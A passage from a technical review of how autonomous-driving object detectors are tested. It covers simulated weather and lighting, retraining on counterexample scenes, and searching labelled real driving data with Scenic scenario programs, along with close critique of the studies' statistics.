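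A cleaner test would place a car 20 metres ahead and compare four versions of the scene, with the sun low in front of the camera or low behind it, and the road wet or dry. Kim and colleagues' scenario of merging cars in Grand Theft Auto V already had the rising sun ahead, so it could supply one of the four. CARLA has separate settings for water on the road and falling rain, so the tester can make the road wet without adding rain. The tester must set the sun's direction relative to the camera, because the same compass direction can cause glare on one street and none on the next.

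### What the engine draws and what it leaves out

CARLA's rain setting produces puddles, falling rain and water droplets on the camera, and moving the sun changes glare, reflections and shadows. These effects may not match what a real camera records. According to *Adver-City* (2024), a CARLA dataset of bad weather, current simulators can't reproduce bad weather accurately. *SCOPE* (2024), another CARLA dataset, adds its own rain streaks, along with drops on the windscreen or lens. Drops on the glass blur the same part of every image until they move, so a detector can miss a car in many images in a row.

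In CARLA, lowering the sun to create a night scene doesn't automatically switch on the cars' headlights, so the tester's script has to do that. Otherwise, the test measures how well the detector finds unlit cars, which is harder than finding cars in most real night driving. The fog formula in *FogDrive* uses a single fog colour A for the whole image, so it can't produce the bright haze in front of a headlight, although half of the dataset's scenes take place at night. *SCOPE* leaves out fog at night, on the grounds that the combination is less likely.

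Sensor noise also gets worse in the dark. A camera pixel counts photons, and a count of N typically varies by √N, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day varies by 1%, while one that collects 100 at night varies by 10%. Darkening a rendered image doesn't add this noise. CARLA can add grain, automatic exposure and a glow around bright lamps, but these are general game-engine effects that the tester would have to match to a particular camera. Exposure is especially important when headlights approach, because a real camera may darken the whole image to avoid overexposing them, and an unlit car beside them can then disappear.

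Thick artificial fog is probably too easy for a detector trained on it because the images lack noise. At 75 metres in the densest *FogDrive* fog, about 1% of the original contrast remains, or at most 3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. A network can learn to use a difference that small if the image has no noise, but noise in a real camera could easily hide it.

Comparing rendered images with photographs is not enough to show whether the weather is realistic. *Adver-City* makes this comparison for its rainy scenes using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a neural network extracts. A small distance doesn't guarantee that a detector makes the same mistakes on both sets. Panwar and colleagues found a similar problem when they used software to remove fog from their images. The method that restored the clear images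 most faithfully, by a wide margin, gave YOLOv8-m no advantage over a simple method from 2009.

### Synthetic and real drops compared

Sun and colleagues also measured how much the same kind of network loses in real bad weather. Their clearest comparison is for semantic segmentation, where a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road, sky or car. They trained the network on daytime images from three collections and tested it on night and rain images from the same collection. The scores show how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones:

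| Collection | Source | Day | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | CARLA | 83.6 | 42.8 (−49%) | 54.6 (−35%) |
| VIPER | Grand Theft Auto V | 59.3 | 55.1 (−7%) | 53.0 (−11%) |
| BDD100K | Photographs | 47.9 | 20.6 (−57%) | 37.6 (−22%) |

CARLA's night harmed segmentation nearly as much as real night did, and its rain did more harm than real rain. The game's night and rain did much less harm than the real conditions. If the game's conditions are also too mild for detectors, Fremont and colleagues' rainy midnights were too easy, and a detector with the same training gap could perform considerably worse on a real rainy night. That is only a guess, because the same weather can affect segmentation and detection differently.

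The paper's comparison for detection is rougher. Faster R-CNN trained on clear days in BDD100K had an average precision of 0.318 on clear days and 0.265 on average under other conditions, a loss of 17%. In *SHIFT*, the average precision was 46.9 on clear days and 33.9 on average under the six other conditions, a loss of 28%. The synthetic drop is larger, but the two averages may weight the conditions differently, and *SHIFT* may contain thicker fog. Sun and colleagues conclude that their simulated results follow the same trend as the real ones. Their figures support the conclusion that night and rain cause serious losses in both, but not that the losses are similar in size.

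Newer detectors still have trouble with real nights. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors, including YOLO11m and DETR, on 12,424 clear daytime photographs from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a collection of photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The largest loss in mAP, 62.9%, occurred at night and is close to the 67% that Faster R-CNN lost in *SHIFT*.

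This agreement is less convincing than it looks. Mahin and colleagues averaged the scores for cars, buses, trucks and people with equal weight. The night photographs contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so half of the score depends on 79 vehicles. Scores for cars were comparatively stable across the conditions and scores for buses fell most, so the loss for cars at night was probably smaller than 62.9%.

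Changing from BDD100K to ACDC also changed the cameras and places, which can lower the score even in good weather. Kim, Jeon and Lim measured such an effect between KITTI and CARLA. YOLOv7x's average precision for cars was 0.808 on KITTI and 0.669 in dry CARLA scenes, a drop two thirds as large as the one they later measured for extreme rain. ACDC includes matching photographs taken in clear conditions, and a tester who drew boxes on those could measure the loss due to weather alone.

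Real test sets are also often small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of Foggy Driving, which has only 101 images. Average precision, the main score in most of these studies, can also hide a drop in performance at night. If a detector's confidence falls evenly in the dark, the order of its boxes and its average precision can stay the same while it misses many more cars at a fixed confidence threshold.

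## Retraining a detector on the scenes it failed

Several of these failures seem to come from gaps in the training images, such as too few rainy nights or too few cars close to the camera. A tester who can generate the missing scenes can try to fix this by adding them to the training set and retraining the detector. This works well when the training and test images come from the same generator, but the gains are smaller on photographs. Recent studies have had conflicting results on whether adding scenes that a detector fails helps more than adding random ones.

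### Collecting counterexamples

Dreossi and colleagues tested this idea on SqueezeDet with their 2018 generator. Their software keeps each picture on which precision or recall is below 0.75. Each picture has at most three cars, so the software keeps it if the detector misses one car, or if it draws one surplus box without having found all three cars. Once the software has collected enough counterexamples, the researchers add them to the training set, retrain the detector and start again.

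The first detector learned from 1,500 random pictures. On 750 others, it had 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall. Of 10,000 random pictures, 103 were counterexamples, so a tester would need about 73,000 random pictures to find 750 counterexamples.

Dreossi and colleagues compared four ways of choosing scenes, including uniform random sampling, the Halton sequence, and random sampling with a rule that counterexamples must differ from each other by a distance of at least 0.5. This distance counts 1 for each difference in background or car model, then adds the straight-line distance between the two pictures' car positions and image settings. A single different car model gives a distance of at least 1, so the rule can reject only pictures that have the same background and car models as an earlier counterexample.

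The fourth, cross-entropy sampling, is an active search. It draws a batch of scenes from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards the scenes where the detector did worst, and draws again. If the cars in the first batch stand at 0.5 on average, halfway across the road, but those in the worst scenes stand around 0.8, the next batch will centre near 0.8.

With each method, the researchers collected 1,500 counterexamples, put half into the training set and kept half for testing. For comparison, they tried ordinary augmentation, which alters existing training images. They cropped, mirrored and blurred half of the original 1,500. The table shows averages over five experiments, on a mixture of counterexamples from all four methods and on those from the cross-entropy search alone:

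| Training set | Mixed test: precision | Mixed test: recall | Cross-entropy test: precision | Cross-entropy test: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1 | 76.3 | 37.2 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69.9 | 81.4 | 39.2 | 51.2 |
| Random counterexamples | 77.0 | 88.2 | 58.9 | 72.4 |
| Halton counterexamples | 79.8 | 88.3 | 56.4 | 66.9 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 78.4 | 78.7 | 61.4 | 70.1 |
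| Random with minimum distance | 76.7 | 88.2 | 60.6 | 72.0 |

Some of the improvement over the first row would probably have appeared without any change to the training data. The test pictures are ones the original detector got wrong, and some of those mistakes will be accidents of one training run. A second detector trained on the same 1,500 pictures from a different random start would get some of them right. The paper has no such control, so the gain of about five points from ordinary augmentation may not be a real improvement.

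It is safer to compare the retrained detectors with each other. On the mixed test, counterexamples gave a precision 7 to 10 points higher than ordinary augmentation did. But the counterexamples also added new combinations of cars and roads, which the altered copies used in ordinary augmentation did not. The paper doesn't test adding 750 new random pictures, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from new scenes in general. Only about eight of those pictures would have been counterexamples, so they would probably have helped less.

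The cross-entropy counterexamples raised recall by 21 points on their own test set but by only two on the mixed one, as one would expect if the search concentrated on a narrow group of failures. Dreossi and colleagues preferred the Halton sequence overall and reported that it raised recall by an average of 14.57 points across all five test sets. However, their table gives 13.3 points for Halton and 14.6 for random sampling. Halton sampling had slightly better precision, but on these figures the two methods performed similarly.

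All the test pictures came from the generator, which pastes cars into scenes, so this experiment can't show whether the retrained detector does better on a real street.

### Using an error table to choose new scenes

Dreossi and colleagues call their table of counterexamples an error table. It lists the generator's settings and descriptions such as "forest road" or "white car". They used different methods for features with a natural order and features without one.

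For ordered features, they calculated the first principal component, the direction in which the failing scenes vary most. Suppose a detector fails in dark pictures wherever the car stands. The failures will have similar brightness but many different car positions, so the component will have a large value for position and a small one for brightness. Here brightness, the feature with the small value, is the one that matters, and the tester can vary the car's position freely and still get failures.

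The paper explains the method this way, but also interprets one set of large values as evidence that the detector is sensitive to those features. In the main experiment, the values were 0.77 for the first car's sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. If the paper's explanation of the method is right, the failures depended more on the image settings than on that car's position. This conclusion is uncertain, because a feature drawn from a wider range tends to get a larger value whether or not it affects the detector.

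For unordered features, the software finds the combinations that occur most often. In one set of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. The paper sums this up as "The model does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". Thirteen pictures are too few to support that claim, especially since the paper doesn't report how often the detector succeeded on the same combination.

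The table was still useful for finding more failures. In the main experiment, the most frequent cars were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When the researchers restricted the generator to settings based on the table, 329 of 10,000 pictures were counterexamples, three times as many as with random sampling. Sampling with the Halton sequence produced 287 without any table, so the advantage over that method was small.

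Retraining with 250 pictures chosen this way gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1% on the mixed test, almost the same as with 750 random counterexamples. Dreossi and colleagues credit the error table with this saving, but another of their experiments suggests that about 250 random counterexamples would have been enough too. On a separate test set, precision was 82.0% after retraining with about 255 random counterexamples and 80.0% after retraining with 750.

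### Three rounds of retraining

That other experiment repeated the whole loop, using random sampling. In each round, Dreossi and colleagues tried four quantities of counterexamples, from 8% to 50% of the size of the training set, and looked for new failures of the best resulting detector. Each cell shows precision, then recall:

| Best detector | Original test | First counterexamples | Second counterexamples | Third counterexamples |
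|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 98.5, 98.4 | 69.6, 79.8 | | |
| After round 1 (17% added) | 98.8, 99.1 | 82.0, 92.2 | 59.2, 84.1 | |
| After round 2 (50% added) | 99.0, 99.4 | 86.5, 93.4 | 82.2, 91.9 | 53.1, 70.2 |
| After round 3 (17% added) | 99.7, 99.7 | 83.8, 91.2 | 81.0, 90.4 | 87.9, 94.7 |

The last score in each of the first three rows is low because the software selected those pictures for the mistakes that detector made on them. The time it took to find them is a better sign of progress. The three rounds took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped a fourth after more than 50. With random sampling, search time should be roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate. If each round looked for the same number of counterexamples, the failure rate had fallen to about an eighth of its original level or less by the fourth round.

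Scores on the original test rose slightly in each round, so retraining on unusual scenes didn't make the detector worse at ordinary ones, as it sometimes can. The detector does seem to have lost some of its earlier gains. After the third round, precision on the first set of counterexamples fell from 86.5% to 83.8%, and to 75.1% when the researchers added 50% instead of 17%. The paper gives no spread for the five runs behind each average, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

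### Copies of one failure or a broader scenario

Fremont and colleagues started from the single image in which SqueezeDet had drawn three boxes on one car. Having traced the fault mainly to close cars, they replaced 400 of the detector's 4,000 training images and retrained it. All 400 were images with one car, so the mixture of one to four cars stayed the same. They tried three kinds of replacement and tested each detector on 400 general scenes:

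| Replacement images | Precision | Recall | Missed, per 100 cars | Wrong boxes, per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 | 7 | 19 |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image | 78.7 | 92.1 | 8 | 25 |
| Close cars | 87.4 | 91.6 | 8 | 13 |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 | 8 | 18 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from precision and recall. After retraining on close cars, the detector drew about six fewer wrong boxes per 100 cars and missed about one more car. The test set has about 1,000 cars, so a drop of 1.1 points in recall could be chance. The gain of 1.1 points in precision from close cars at a shallow angle could also be chance, because the paper gives one figure per detector and no spread between training runs. The gain of 4.5 points in precision from close cars in general is more convincing.

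The copies probably did harm because they replaced 400 varied scenes and all showed the same car on the same road at nearly the same angle. A network can reduce its training error on such copies by memorising that car and road, without learning anything about other close cars. Fremont and colleagues also suspected overfitting. Dreossi and colleagues applied ordinary augmentation to hundreds of different images and saw no such drop, so the result doesn't show that augmentation is harmful in general.

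In the broader scenario, the distance stayed short while the car's model and colour, the road and the weather varied between images. Each of the 13 car models appeared in about 31 of the 400 images. The network could no longer rely on one car or one background, and had to learn to draw a single box around any large car in front of it. Limiting the angle reduced this variety again, probably with little benefit, because the earlier tests suggested that angle hardly mattered once a car was close.

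The published scores cover only general scenes, so they don't show how many of the detector's failures on close cars disappeared. Every test image came from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, as in the same researchers' experiment with 5% overlap scenes.

### From generated images to photographs

When a tester adds rendered scenes that a detector failed on to a training set of photographs, the network can learn to recognize rendered images instead of correcting the failure. Suppose the detector draws three boxes around a close car, the photographs contain few close cars, and the tester adds many rendered ones. The network may learn to draw one box around a large car with smooth, noiseless paint but still draw three around a real one. Also adding rendered scenes of ordinary traffic should help, because a rendered look would then no longer predict a close car.

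A detector's accuracy on real images can depend heavily on which synthetic images it was trained on. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compares detectors trained only on synthetic collections and tested on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs. Average precision for cars was 29.8% with VIPER (from Grand Theft Auto V), 44.2% with SHIFT (from CARLA), 67.6% with RealDriveSim's own images and 74.3% with Synscapes. These collections also differ in their streets and traffic, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the renderer.

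A detector may also learn only the 3D models used in retraining, as AlexNet did when Alcorn and colleagues trained it on strange poses. Neither Dreossi and colleagues nor Fremont and colleagues reports keeping any car models out of training for the test. A tester could easily do so, and could also keep some roads out. Passing such a test would show only that the retraining works on scenes from one generator, so the final test needs to use photographs.

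### MetaOD: pasting objects into real photographs

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) describes MetaOD, a system that tests detectors on edited photographs. MetaOD cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another, where it covers none of the existing objects. The detector should then return the same boxes for those objects as before. If it loses one of those boxes or adds a box elsewhere, the picture counts as a failure. This check needs no human labels, but it can't reveal a car that the detector missed both before and after the change.

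For the retraining experiment, Wang and Su trained a small detector, SSD MobileNet, on 900 photographs from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. They generated 18,707 pictures from these photographs on which it failed, then continued training in three different ways and tested on 100 other photographs:

| Images used in further training | mAP |
|---|---|
| The same 900 photographs | 9.3 |
| The photographs and 900 pictures that had caused failures | 10.5 |
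| The photographs and 900 generated pictures, not selected for failure | 8.6 |

The last row is the control missing from the study by Dreossi and colleagues. It suggests that retraining on pictures the detector had failed on helped more than retraining on generated pictures in general. But with one training run per row and only 100 test photographs, a difference of 1.2 or 1.9 points is weak evidence. The scores are also very low, out of a possible 100. The detector had trained on its 900 photographs more than 10,000 times before the comparison, so it may have been badly overfitted.

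The labels were also incomplete. Wang and Su reused the original photograph's labels for each generated picture, so the pasted object had no box. Training would therefore have penalised the detector for correctly finding a pasted car. This may be why unselected pictures lowered the score, and repeating the experiment with complete labels could give a different result.

### Are hard scenes better than random ones?

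Recent studies have mostly used detectors that estimate a three-dimensional box from camera images. In *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*, Zanjani, Abati and colleagues (2025) reconstructed recorded drives from nuScenes as clouds of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. They could then add a vehicle at an exactly known position and render it from all six of the recording car's cameras.

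To make hard examples, they tried 16 random placements and kept the one on which the detector had the highest loss, a measure of its error during training. They compared these with ordinary random placements, using real nuScenes images for the test:

| Training images | FCOS3D, mAP | SparseBEV, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 32.57 | 35.77 |
| Real, plus objects in random places | 33.20 | 37.17 |
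| Real, plus objects in hard places | 33.51 | 36.73 |

All the detectors trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. Hard placements were slightly better for one detector and slightly worse for the other. Choosing placements with heavy overlap instead of light overlap made no clear difference either (36.41 against 36.51). Zanjani and colleagues suggest that random placement works well because it supplies both easy and hard examples. Nearly all the random pictures from Dreossi and colleagues' generator were easy for their detector, which may be why failures were more useful there.

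Even random insertion hardly helped with cars, probably because the real training images already contained enough of them. SparseBEV's average precision rose only from 56.0 to 56.1 for cars, compared with 38.8 to 42.6 for buses. The results do make it seem less likely that retraining improves detection only of the specific 3D models inserted. SparseBEV scored 36.94 with a single inserted model per class, close to its 37.17 with about ten.

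*DualDiff+* (2025), which describes an image generator for street scenes, reports a clearer advantage for difficult scenes. With 10% more nuScenes data, generating "corner cases" improved mAP by 2.06% over generating randomly chosen scenes, and by 1.7% when an older generator, MagicDrive, supplied the images. But doing better than random choice doesn't guarantee an improvement over using no generated images. Zanjani and colleagues found that adding MagicDrive's images lowered SparseBEV's mAP from 35.77 to 34.19.

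Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, come closest to a modern version of the counterexample loop. In each of three rounds, they picked the 75 nuScenes validation scenes with the lowest scores and noted which classes of object the detector found hardest there. For each scene, they retrieved 16 similar clips from the training set. A GPT-6 model then edited the first frame of each clip by adding objects or changing the weather, and a video generator produced the rest. They retrained the detector, StreamPETR, on the real images and all the videos so far:

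| Training images | Generated frames per real frame | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.82 |
| Real, plus regenerated versions of the training scenes | 0.94 | 41.89 |
| Real, plus targeted videos, round 1 | 0.17 | 44.17 |
| Real, plus targeted videos, round 3 | 0.48 | 45.98 |

The gain of more than six points over training on real images alone is large, and it was measured on real images. But Yao and colleagues used the same 150 validation scenes to choose their targets and to calculate the final score. Although they never trained on those scenes, they chose weather, objects and street layouts to match the worst half of them, so the score might be lower on real scenes not used to make these choices. The comparison with regenerated scenes also doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because only the targeted videos contained new objects. The paper compares random and targeted selection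 by the edits they led to, and gives no detection score for random selection.

Image generators can also get the labels wrong, which a game engine rarely does. Yao and colleagues had the GPT-6 model plan all its edits at once, without looking at the results. Of 1,248 insertions, the software accepted 117 that had not changed the target area at all. Training on these would have taught the detector to find objects that weren't there. In the main experiment, a second model located each inserted object, and the software fitted the bounding box to it.

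Other work targets rare object classes instead of observed failures. In *SynthDrive* (2025), adding 20% synthetic data to nuScenes raised the mAP of another 3D detector, BEVFormer, by 2.1%, with a gain of 4.0% for motorcycles. But *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) found that generated images didn't improve results uniformly across six datasets, and that filtering the images for quality didn't consistently help.

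A detector can also do badly in a place that its training images don't cover. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tests synthetic images made from a digital copy of a real target area. The detector DETR3D had an mAP of 39.98 after training on real images from elsewhere, and 51.02 after training on those and synthetic images, including ones of the target area. With only real images of the target area, it reached 48.83. Adding synthetic images therefore more than made up for the lack of real ones from the target area, though the combined training set was also more varied. The paper also includes a preliminary attempt at editing a recording so that an ordinary car overtakes and stops.

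## Searching real driving data for scenes that failed in simulation

Before retraining a detector on a simulated failure, a tester should find out whether the detector also fails on real images of the same scene. The tester can set up the scene in front of a real camera, as *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* did on a small scale, but this takes a lot of work for each scene. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching existing recordings for the scene instead. Software finds labelled photographs that match the Scenic program describing the failure, and the tester runs the detector on them.

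Neither this paper nor its 2025 extension to video includes that last step. The researchers measured how well the software finds matching scenes, but they ran no detector on simulated or real images. Their work provides a way to test whether failures in simulation recur in real data, but it doesn't show how often they do.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't occur in reality. False confidence arises when a simulator is too easy and hides real failures. Searching recordings for scenes that failed in simulation can expose only false alarms. To find false confidence, the tester would also have to retrieve photographs of scenes the detector handled well in simulation.

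### When a photograph matches a program

The search uses labels instead of pixels. Each photograph needs a label with the position, heading and type of every object, and a map of the roads in the same coordinates. Under the simplest definition, a label matches if the program could have generated it, meaning it has a non-zero probability (or probability density) under the program.

This is too strict, because a real street usually contains more objects than the program, and the label may lack some of the program's features. Kim and colleagues therefore compare only the features that both have, and allow extra objects. A label matches if the program can generate a scene s, and there is a mapping C from the objects in s to distinct labelled objects, such that

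s(o, f) = label(C(o), f)

for every object o in s and every shared feature f. A program with two cars can thus match a street with twenty, as long as some pair of them fits.

The paper's example program places the camera car on a road and another car 4 to 10 metres ahead of it, outside any intersection. Suppose a label gives positions in metres east and north of some point on the map. The camera car is at (2, 20) on a road running north. Car A is at (2, 27), also facing north, and car B is at (−2, 35), coming the other way. An intersection begins 40 metres north. If the software maps the program's second car to B, the match fails, because B isn't straight ahead of the camera car. It then tries A (treating the cars as points for simplicity):

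| Feature | What the program allows | Value in the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera car's position | Any point on the road | (2, 20) | Possible |
| Camera car's heading | The direction of traffic, 0° | 0° | Possible |
| Car A's position | (2, 20 + d), with d from 4 to 10 | (2, 27) | Possible, with d = 7 |
| Car A's heading | 0° on this straight road | 0° | Possible |
| Extra condition | Outside the intersection | 13 m before it | Met |

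The label matches, and car B makes no difference. The program also sets the hour between 10 pm and midnight, but this label doesn't include the hour, so a photograph taken at noon would also match.

If car A stood 30 centimetres further to the right, the label would not match, because the program puts the second car exactly straight ahead. Real cars rarely line up exactly, so the tester has to write some tolerance into the program. Kim and colleagues' program for a two-lane road, for example, lets cars deviate by up to 1 metre sideways and 15 degrees in heading. A normal distribution accepts too much, because its density is never zero. A program that uses one to place a bicycle about 3 metres to the right also accepts a bicycle 30 metres to the right.

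### Checking one feature at a time

The software turns each feature into constraints for a solver, a program that determines whether any values of the unknowns satisfy them all. For "on the road", it divides the road into triangles and requires the point to lie in one of them. For "ahead of", the constraint is

c = e + d × (−sin h, cos h), with 4 ≤ d ≤ 10

where e and h are the camera car's position and heading, c is the other car's position and d is the unknown distance.

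One large formula could contain the constraints for every feature and every possible mapping, but Kim and colleagues found that solvers struggled with it beyond toy examples. They check the features in order of dependence instead. Once a feature passes, the software replaces it with its labelled value. After the first two rows of the table, e is (2, 20) and h is 0, so the constraint on car A's position shrinks to

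27 = 20 + d, with 4 ≤ d ≤ 10

The triangles, sine and cosine are gone, leaving only one unknown. The software also stops checking a mapping at the first feature that fails, and skips any other mapping that begins the same way.

Features that depend on the same hidden quantity must be checked together. Suppose a program picks a spot on the kerb and places one car 2 to 4 metres to its right and another 1 to 3 metres to its left. If the labelled cars are at 10 and 1 metres, measured from left to right, the spot must be between 6 and 8 metres for the right-hand car and between 2 and 4 metres for the left-hand car. No single spot works for both, even though each car passes when checked by itself.

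Finding the right mapping can still take a long time. With three program cars besides the camera car, and 20 labelled cars, there are 6,840 possible mappings (20 × 19 × 18). In Kim and colleagues' tests, run time grew exponentially with the number of objects when the software had to find the mapping, but only about linearly when it was given the mapping.

### A search through 700 photographs

To test the search, Kim and colleagues used 700 nuScenes photographs from Boston and five scenarios. Three people searched the same photographs by hand, and only those that all three had selected counted as human matches:

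| Scenario | Found by all three people | Found by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing the camera car or across its path | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against traffic, with a vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the lane on the right | 0 | 0 |

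The software found all 49 photographs that the people had agreed on, plus 20 more. Twelve of the 20 were real matches that the people had missed, including both photographs of driving against traffic. The other eight were wrong because of inaccurate labels, such as one that put a pedestrian in the intersection instead of on the pavement beside it. This means 61 of the software's 69 matches were correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, since a photograph was left out of their total if even one person missed it.

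Each search took between 7 and 40 minutes, so the five together took at least 68 minutes. A person needed about an hour for all five. The software was no faster on this small collection, though it can run unattended. At the same speed, searching a million photographs for one scenario would take between one and six weeks on one machine.

Kim and colleagues left out photographs with more than four objects, because people might overlook objects that were partly hidden. Their results are therefore a poor guide to searches for queues and heavily overlapping cars, which mostly occur in crowded scenes.

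### Extending the search to video

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to video, building on Shanker's 2024 master's thesis of the same title. A video's label must also include the behaviour of each object at each moment, such as "follow lane" or "change lane". The researchers obtained these behaviours from a prediction model.

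The software translates each behaviour in the Scenic program into a state machine, a set of states with conditions for moving between them. In one example, a car follows its lane until the distance to a stationary car falls below a threshold, then changes lane. The threshold can be anywhere from 1 to 15 metres, so at most distances the program allows both behaviours:

| Time step | Distance | Behaviours the program allows | Behaviour in the label |
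|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | Follow lane | Follow lane |
| 1 | 14 m | Follow or change lane | Follow lane |
| 2 | 10 m | Follow or change lane | Change lane |
| 3 | 6.0 m | Follow or change lane | Change lane |
| 4 | 1.4 m | Follow or change lane | Follow lane |

The software first checks the opening scene with the 2021 method, then moves the state machines forward one time step at a time. A stretch of video matches if every object's labelled behaviour is possible at each step, for as many consecutive steps as the tester specifies. This video matches, but so would one in which the car stayed in its lane throughout. A tester who wants a lane change has to check the matching videos for one.

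Kim and colleagues compared their software with two commercial models that answer questions about images, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They used five nuScenes videos for each of four scenarios:

| Scenario | Scenic search | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car changes lane to avoid a stationary car | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Car waits for an oncoming car, then turns left | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
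| Car passes a pedestrian walking in its lane | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Car yields to another car, then turns right | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| Average run time | 0.06 s | 41.19 s | 6.33 s |

With only 20 videos, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 60% is about 14 percentage points, so the lead over GPT-4o could be chance. The commercial models also had a harder task, because they had to identify each object in the scenario from the images, while the Scenic search started from labels. The search's run time doesn't include producing those labels. Both commercial models date from 2024, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models.

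The researchers blame label errors for the Scenic search's mistakes. In one video, the label for a car turning left switched to a right turn. Run time grew about linearly with the length of the video but exponentially with the number of objects. With eight objects there can be 40,320 mappings, and the search exceeded its 10-second limit.

### Letting a language model write the search

More recently, language models have been used to write the search program from a description in plain English. Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, built a test of 10,000 such descriptions for 1,000 recorded drives from Argoverse 2. The generated programs scored 50.1 out of 100 for finding the right objects at the right moments, while a method that compared pictures of each object directly with the text scored 17.2 with the same object tracks. However, Davidson and colleagues had produced most of the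 descriptions from the same building blocks that the programs use, which probably favoured the programs. The programs also failed on descriptions of weather and light, for which they had no building blocks.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, filled some of these gaps by using a model to judge colour, weather, road surface and occlusion from the images. This change and more robust rules for motion raised their score on the validation drives from 24.0 to 31.5. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes the programs and a second model that removes false matches.

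Such checks are essential for rare scenes. In the 2026 challenge, Cao and colleagues identified the right moments with the highest balanced accuracy, 77.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose a search accepts 77% of the moments that fit a description and rejects 77% of those that don't. If the scene occurs in 1% of all moments, only about 3% of the matches are correct.

### What a matching photograph may lack

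A search of real data can't select for the feature that caused a failure if the labels don't record it. At the traffic island in Grand Theft Auto V, SqueezeDet failed on 87.2% of scenes with a nearby PRANGER, one of the game's car models. The nuScenes labels used in 2021 contained only position, heading and type, so a search would return photographs of any nearby car. Even if a detector failed on a much smaller share of these, the original failure could still be real. The tester should therefore remove the PRANGER requirement from the simulated scenes and measure the failure rate again before comparing it with the rate on photographs.

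Labels also often don't record how much of a car is occluded, but software can estimate this from the positions and sizes of the labelled cars. This doesn't work if something unlabelled, such as a hedge, hides the car. Light and colour are harder to infer from positions, so the tester has to use models like those of Cao and colleagues or look at the photographs.

A photograph can match the layout of a simulated scene perfectly and still have different car models, shadows and backgrounds. If the detector often fails on matching photographs despite these differences, that is good evidence that the layout is hard for it. A low failure rate is weaker evidence that the simulated failure was a false alarm, because the photographs may lack a visual detail that the failure depends on.

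A rare scene may have no match in the collection. If none appears in 700 randomly chosen photographs, we can be 95% confident that the scene occurs in fewer than about 0.43% of the collection. As Kim and colleagues point out, the tester then knows which scenes to collect next. Searches also help to estimate how common a scene is on the road, which generated tests can't do. Crossing vehicles made up 1% of the 700 photographs, but because of the four-object limit, this isn't their share of ordinary traffic.

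### How many matching photographs are enough?

Suppose a detector fails on 30% of the simulated scenes from some program, and on 10% of ordinary photographs. If the failure carries over fully, the detector should fail on about 30% of the matching photographs. If the scene is no harder than usual in reality, it should fail on about 10%. The tester needs a number of failures that is unlikely at 10% but likely at 30%. The table uses the lowest number that a detector with a 10% failure rate would reach less than 5% of the time:

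| Matching photographs | Failures needed | Chance of reaching it at a 10% rate | Chance of reaching it at a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 76% |
| 25 | 6 | 3.3% | 81% |
| 40 | 8 | 4.2% | 94% |

The tester needs at least 25 matching photographs for an 80% chance of confirming a real failure. Only one of the five Boston searches, the one for pedestrians, returned that many. The search for crossing vehicles returned seven, which is far too few. A detector with a 10% failure rate would fail on two or more of seven photographs 15% of the time, and two failures out of seven is a rate of nearly 30%.

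This calculation assumes that the tester already knows the 10% rate precisely. If it has to come from a new set of ordinary photographs, the number needed in each set is about

(1.645 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9))² / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 49

Here 0.2 is the average of the two rates, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false confirmation, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A two-sided test, which would also detect a lower failure rate on the matching photographs, needs about 62 in each set.

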